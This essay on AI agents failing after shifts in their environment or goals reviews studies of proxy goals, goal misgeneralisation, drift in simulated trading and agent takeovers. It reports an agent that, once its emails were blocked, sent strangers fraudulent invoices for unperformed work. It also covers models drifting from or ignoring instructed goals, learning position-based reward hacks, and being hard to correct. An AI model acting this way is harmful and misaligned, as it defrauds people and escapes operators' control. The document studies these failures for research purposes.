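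According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would bring the highest profit, and Andon Labs thought this came more from pessimism than from data. Astra's conclusion was still correct for this test. The test offered no long-term returns, so the result isn't evidence that Astra neglects them. Running the same businesses for a year would show whether Astra starts to invest when investments have time to pay off.

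A longer run might not help every agent. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned any revenue, and almost all chose to sleep for most of the time. Qwen 3.8 was more active, but it sent so many emails that service providers blocked them. It recognised the obstacle and changed its plan, sending strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it had never done.

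## What the failures show about the agent's goal

An agent that handles a regime shift badly may still be pursuing the goal in its instructions. Suppose an owner asks an agent to maximize a shop's profit, and each item costs the shop $1.20. The agent finds early on that cutting the price from $2.00 to $1.60 multiplies sales by 2.5, so it keeps the discount. Then demand collapses, and the remaining customers care much less about price.

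| Price | Daily sales before | Daily profit before | Daily sales after | Daily profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 100 | $80 | 50 | $40 |
| $1.60 | 250 | $100 | 60 | $24 |

The agent keeps discounting, which now costs the shop $16 a day. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **An outdated picture of the world.** The agent still wants profit and can see that sales have fallen to 60, but it assumes the discount still multiplies sales by 2.5. It therefore expects to sell only 24 items at full price, for a profit of about $19, and the discount looks better.
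- **A proxy.** The agent is really trying to sell as many items as possible. This matched the owner's goal until demand collapsed, and the discount still sells more items.
- **A weakened hold on the goal.** After months of renewing the discount, the agent goes on renewing it and hardly considers profit.

### Three tests for the same run

Researchers could copy the run after the collapse and give each copy a different message. They could tell one copy that the discount now raises sales by only a fifth, and remind another that the goal is profit. For a third, they could make the proxy and the goal conflict, for example by offering an order for 200 items at $1.10 each. That order would add 200 sales but lose $20, whatever the agent believes about demand.

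| Test | Outdated picture | Proxy | Weakened hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the change | Ends the discount | Keeps the discount | Probably keeps the discount |
| Restate the goal | Keeps the discount | Probably keeps the discount | Compares profits and ends the discount |
| Offer the loss-making order | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses early in a run but may accept late |

A disclosure may confound these tests by reminding the agent of its goal, which may prompt it to recheck its figures. A reminder might also lead the agent to drop a proxy that came from its own notes rather than its training. Researchers would need to compare the results with those of another copy of the agent that receives an irrelevant message, and they should first check that the agent can calculate the profit at each price.

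Some evidence suggests that agents fail because their picture of the environment is outdated. In Singh and colleagues' terminal tasks, telling agents about the change restored most of the success they had lost. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for an inaccurate picture inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and used its internal activations to reconstruct its map of its own position, the walls and the target. On average, 57.9% of the model's suboptimal moves were optimal on the reconstructed map.

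That figure probably overstates how many errors came from a wrong map. The reconstruction identified only about 70% of squares correctly, and some bad moves would match an inaccurate map by chance.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent learns a proxy for the intended goal in training, then competently pursues that proxy in conditions where the two no longer match. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) gave the first experimental demonstration. The agents were neural networks that learned simple video games from rewards, not language models.

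In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the far right and usually ignored the coin. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

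More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere in a level.

Another game from Langosco and colleagues is closer to a regime shift. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The shop's discount is similar, because a habit that served the goal stops serving it when conditions reverse.

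Langosco and colleagues also define the failure formally. The agent's reward must be low, and its behaviour must be better explained by some goal than by a fixed routine. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 99.9% that an agent heading for the target's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation requires a list of every goal the agent might have, which is easy to write when each goal is a square on a grid but impractical for a simulated company.

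Misgeneralisation differs from misspecification, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines as training an AI on an objective that fails to capture what people want. The CoinRun failure was misgeneralisation, because the reward was correct. The revenue target that led to circular trades in CoffeeBench was closer to misspecification, because the instructions used a poor measure.

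Because a language model's weights stay fixed during a run, sixty profitable days can't train the shop agent to pursue a proxy. A proxy would have to come from the model's earlier training or from its context, such as the note "discounts work". Arghal and colleagues found a possible example of a proxy from training. When they removed the door that a key opened, their agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually lead to progress in games.

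Later experiments show that language models can also learn proxies during training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer in the training questions was always option A, and the model learned to choose answers by position.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as either of two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer the questions, but the reward had trained it to act as Alice, who refuses them when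 they are labelled B.

The researchers planted both characters and describe the set-up as artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. But it does show that a model can do well in training and fail completely elsewhere, even on identical questions.

### Goal drift in simulated stock trading

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was given. Weaker commitment to the goal is only one possible cause. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random seeds per setting.

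In one setting, the agent's instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but didn't order a change. All four models drifted from the goal when the instructions only stated it. Adding that it was the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced the drift.

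In a harder setting, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a set size. It then had to recognise that this phase was over, minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that pursued the final goal from the start:

drift through action = share of budget invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test run

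drift through inaction = share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks at the end of the test run − the same share in the baseline

Negative results count as zero. If an agent invests 60% of its budget in suitable stocks and the baseline invests 80%, the agent's drift through action is 0.2. If 30% of the agent's final portfolio is in high-emission stocks, compared with 5% of the baseline's, its drift through inaction is 0.25.

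Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly for up to about 100,000 tokens. It showed no drift through action in 240 runs of this kind and only slight drift through inaction in the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 steps.

Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action, although the two scores measure different things and are hard to compare directly. When the fund faced no outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept buying stocks that fit the new goal but increasingly failed to sell its old ones. An agent that had come to prefer profit would probably have bought profitable stocks as well, so Haiku seems to have applied the right goal to new decisions without reconsidering earlier ones.

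The researchers also tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so length alone wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. This suggests agents tend to copy the pattern of their own past replies, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

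Reminders of the goal may help with this kind of drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in long conversations levelled off, and that reminders lowered the level at which it settled.

The direction of drift can also depend on values the model already has. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, told GPT-5 mini to put speed ahead of a security check, while comments in the code argued for security. By the ninth of 12 tasks, it broke the instruction in every run. It drifted far less when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. But some of the comments looked like official security reviews or legal notices, so an agent that followed them may have concluded that its employer's wishes had changed. That would be closer to a change in its beliefs than to a weakening of its goal.

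### Continuing another agent's behaviour

Newer models resist the original pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with five newer models, two of them with and without extended reasoning. None of the five drifted noticeably over 30 steps, whereas GPT-4o mini did.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have produced a different ranking.

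In another takeover test, the instructions called for low emissions first and profit afterwards. GPT-4o mini played the first phase and ten more steps, and a newer model then had ten steps to correct the portfolio. After a 16-step first phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift. After a 32-step first phase, only GPT-5.1 did.

Most of the other models identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the old stocks. In a similar test without a takeover, Qwen3-235B called two of its low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell.

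This behaviour complicates the comparison between the two lengths. The drift score is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total money

For a fully invested fund, drift is the share of money in unsuitable stocks. As an example, assume that the budget is the same at every step, share prices don't change, and GPT-4o mini buys only low-emission stocks. A successor that invests correctly for ten steps but never sells ends with a drift of 26/36 (0.72) after the shorter first phase and 42/52 (0.81) after the longer one. The higher scores after 32 steps may therefore come partly from a larger inherited portfolio rather than from weaker adherence to the goal.

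Unclear instructions also caused some of the drift. With the earlier instructions, GPT-5 mini didn't follow the goal perfectly after a takeover. It followed the goal consistently once the researchers added that the budget included money already invested.

Takeovers did less harm in a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients by priority. Most of the newer models recovered fully there. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which again suggests that skill is part of the explanation.

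### A changed goal and a changed world

After a regime shift, the goal is the same but the best way to reach it has changed. The goal can also change while the environment stays the same. Suppose the shop's demand is stable at its new low level and the agent charges the full price. If the owner then decides to close the shop and wants as much stock as possible sold this week, the discount becomes the right choice, even though the customers haven't changed.

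An agent could pass one of these tests and fail the other. When demand collapses, it has to work out from its sales that an old belief is wrong. The owner's decision requires it to give up an old aim, though its beliefs about customers remain useful, and people usually announce a new goal. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana and Man, 2025) changed users' goals during customer service conversations, and GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes in airline bookings, compared with 48.6% for a Gemini model. Those figures measure how well the agents followed a new request, and are little evidence of whether they would notice a fall in demand.

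Menon and colleagues had agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to call for low emissions without telling them. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. With reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched too, and in one run it noted that its earlier trades were the opposite of its mandate. The models that kept pursuing profit may have preferred their old goal, or they may have missed the edit.

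Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, tested programming agents on changes to the code and tools, to the requirements, and to the evidence. They copied each run partway through and introduced a change in only one copy, a paired test that most company simulations lack. All 17 systems did worse with the change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67.4% to 24.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 62.0% to 18.3%. Part of the drop occurred because the changed copies had to pass extra checks, such as whether the agent had looked at current evidence.

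Results varied greatly with the kind of change. Kimi K3 scored 63.5% when a user had edited the code, but every system scored zero when a tool's rules changed or when evidence became outdated. When a new requirement emerged, 13 of the 17 systems scored zero and the best reached 16.2%.

Still, both kinds of failure may come from perseveration, the habit of continuing the same behavior, which doesn't require the agent to prefer either goal. For example, a shop agent that repeats yesterday's price will keep the discount when demand collapses and keep the full price when the owner wants the stock cleared.

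Further tests by Huang and colleagues provide some support for this. They told five systems about the change, then also showed them the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. The last step brought the largest extra gain in four of the five. But the three steps together raised success by only 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, to 17.5% at most, so old context can't be the main cause of most failures. Judging by the scores, none of the three strongest systems was among the five.

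### Skill and goals

A sceptic could argue that these failures reveal little about goals. An agent that can't work out the profit at each price will choose badly whatever it wants, and Arghal and colleagues warn that consistent failure may reflect limited ability. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to separate consistent errors from erratic ones:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right discount is zero. If the agent chooses a 20% discount in all ten runs, the squared bias is 400 and the variance is zero. If it chooses no discount in half the runs and 40% in the other half, the squared bias is still 400, but the variance is also 400, so inconsistency accounts for half the mean squared error. Erratic errors look more like accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Consistent errors are harder to interpret, because a model that always misjudges demand will make the same mistake in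 every run even if its goal is right.

It may be wrong to describe the agent as having a picture of the world. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about attributing beliefs and goals to language models, and proposes testing whether a single hidden value predicts a model's answers to many different questions, as it should if the model acts as if it holds a belief. If the shop agent acts as if it holds a belief about demand, its sales forecast, stock order and price should all fit the same estimate. If they don't, "outdated picture" is a poor description of what went wrong.

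After a shift, an agent pursuing a proxy behaves differently from one pursuing the goal itself. Before demand collapsed, the discount raised both sales and profit, so months of good results are consistent with either aim. Langosco and colleagues make the same point about training, where different goals can produce identical behaviour. Ignoring every failure after a shift, as the sceptic suggests, would therefore discard the evidence most likely to distinguish the two aims.

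The two positions are compatible if researchers test the agent's skill separately. If the agent correctly calculates that the full price earns $40 and the discounted price $24, but keeps the discount, neither poor arithmetic nor outdated beliefs are a good explanation. If it gets the calculation wrong, the run provides almost no evidence about its goal.

### What each explanation means for alignment

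If the agent fails because its beliefs about the environment are outdated, the failure is an accident, and better information should prevent it. The run gives no reason to think the agent's goal is wrong, but it doesn't prove the goal is right either. The agent might be pursuing a proxy that still matches the intended goal after this shift but diverges from it after another.

Pursuing a proxy goal is an alignment problem, and greater skill could make it worse. A more capable agent whose goal is to sell as many items as possible would find more ways to sell them at a loss. Langosco and colleagues argue that capable agents with the wrong goal are more dangerous than incompetent ones for this reason. Varied training is one remedy. Another is to train on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*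 (2025) reports that current versions of this method don't prevent the problem in every case.

If the agent's commitment to its goal fades during a run, good behaviour early on is only weak evidence of good behaviour later. Operators would need to keep checking the agent, restate the goal and perhaps start again with a fresh context. They would also need to be careful when one agent takes over another's work.

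If the agent failed only because it lacked skill, the failure is not evidence that it is aligned or misaligned. The agent may have a bad goal that it can't yet pursue effectively.

Low drift can be a drawback because, as Menon and colleagues point out, an agent that holds firmly to its goal may also be harder to correct. If the goal is wrong, an owner would want the agent to give it up when the instructions change.
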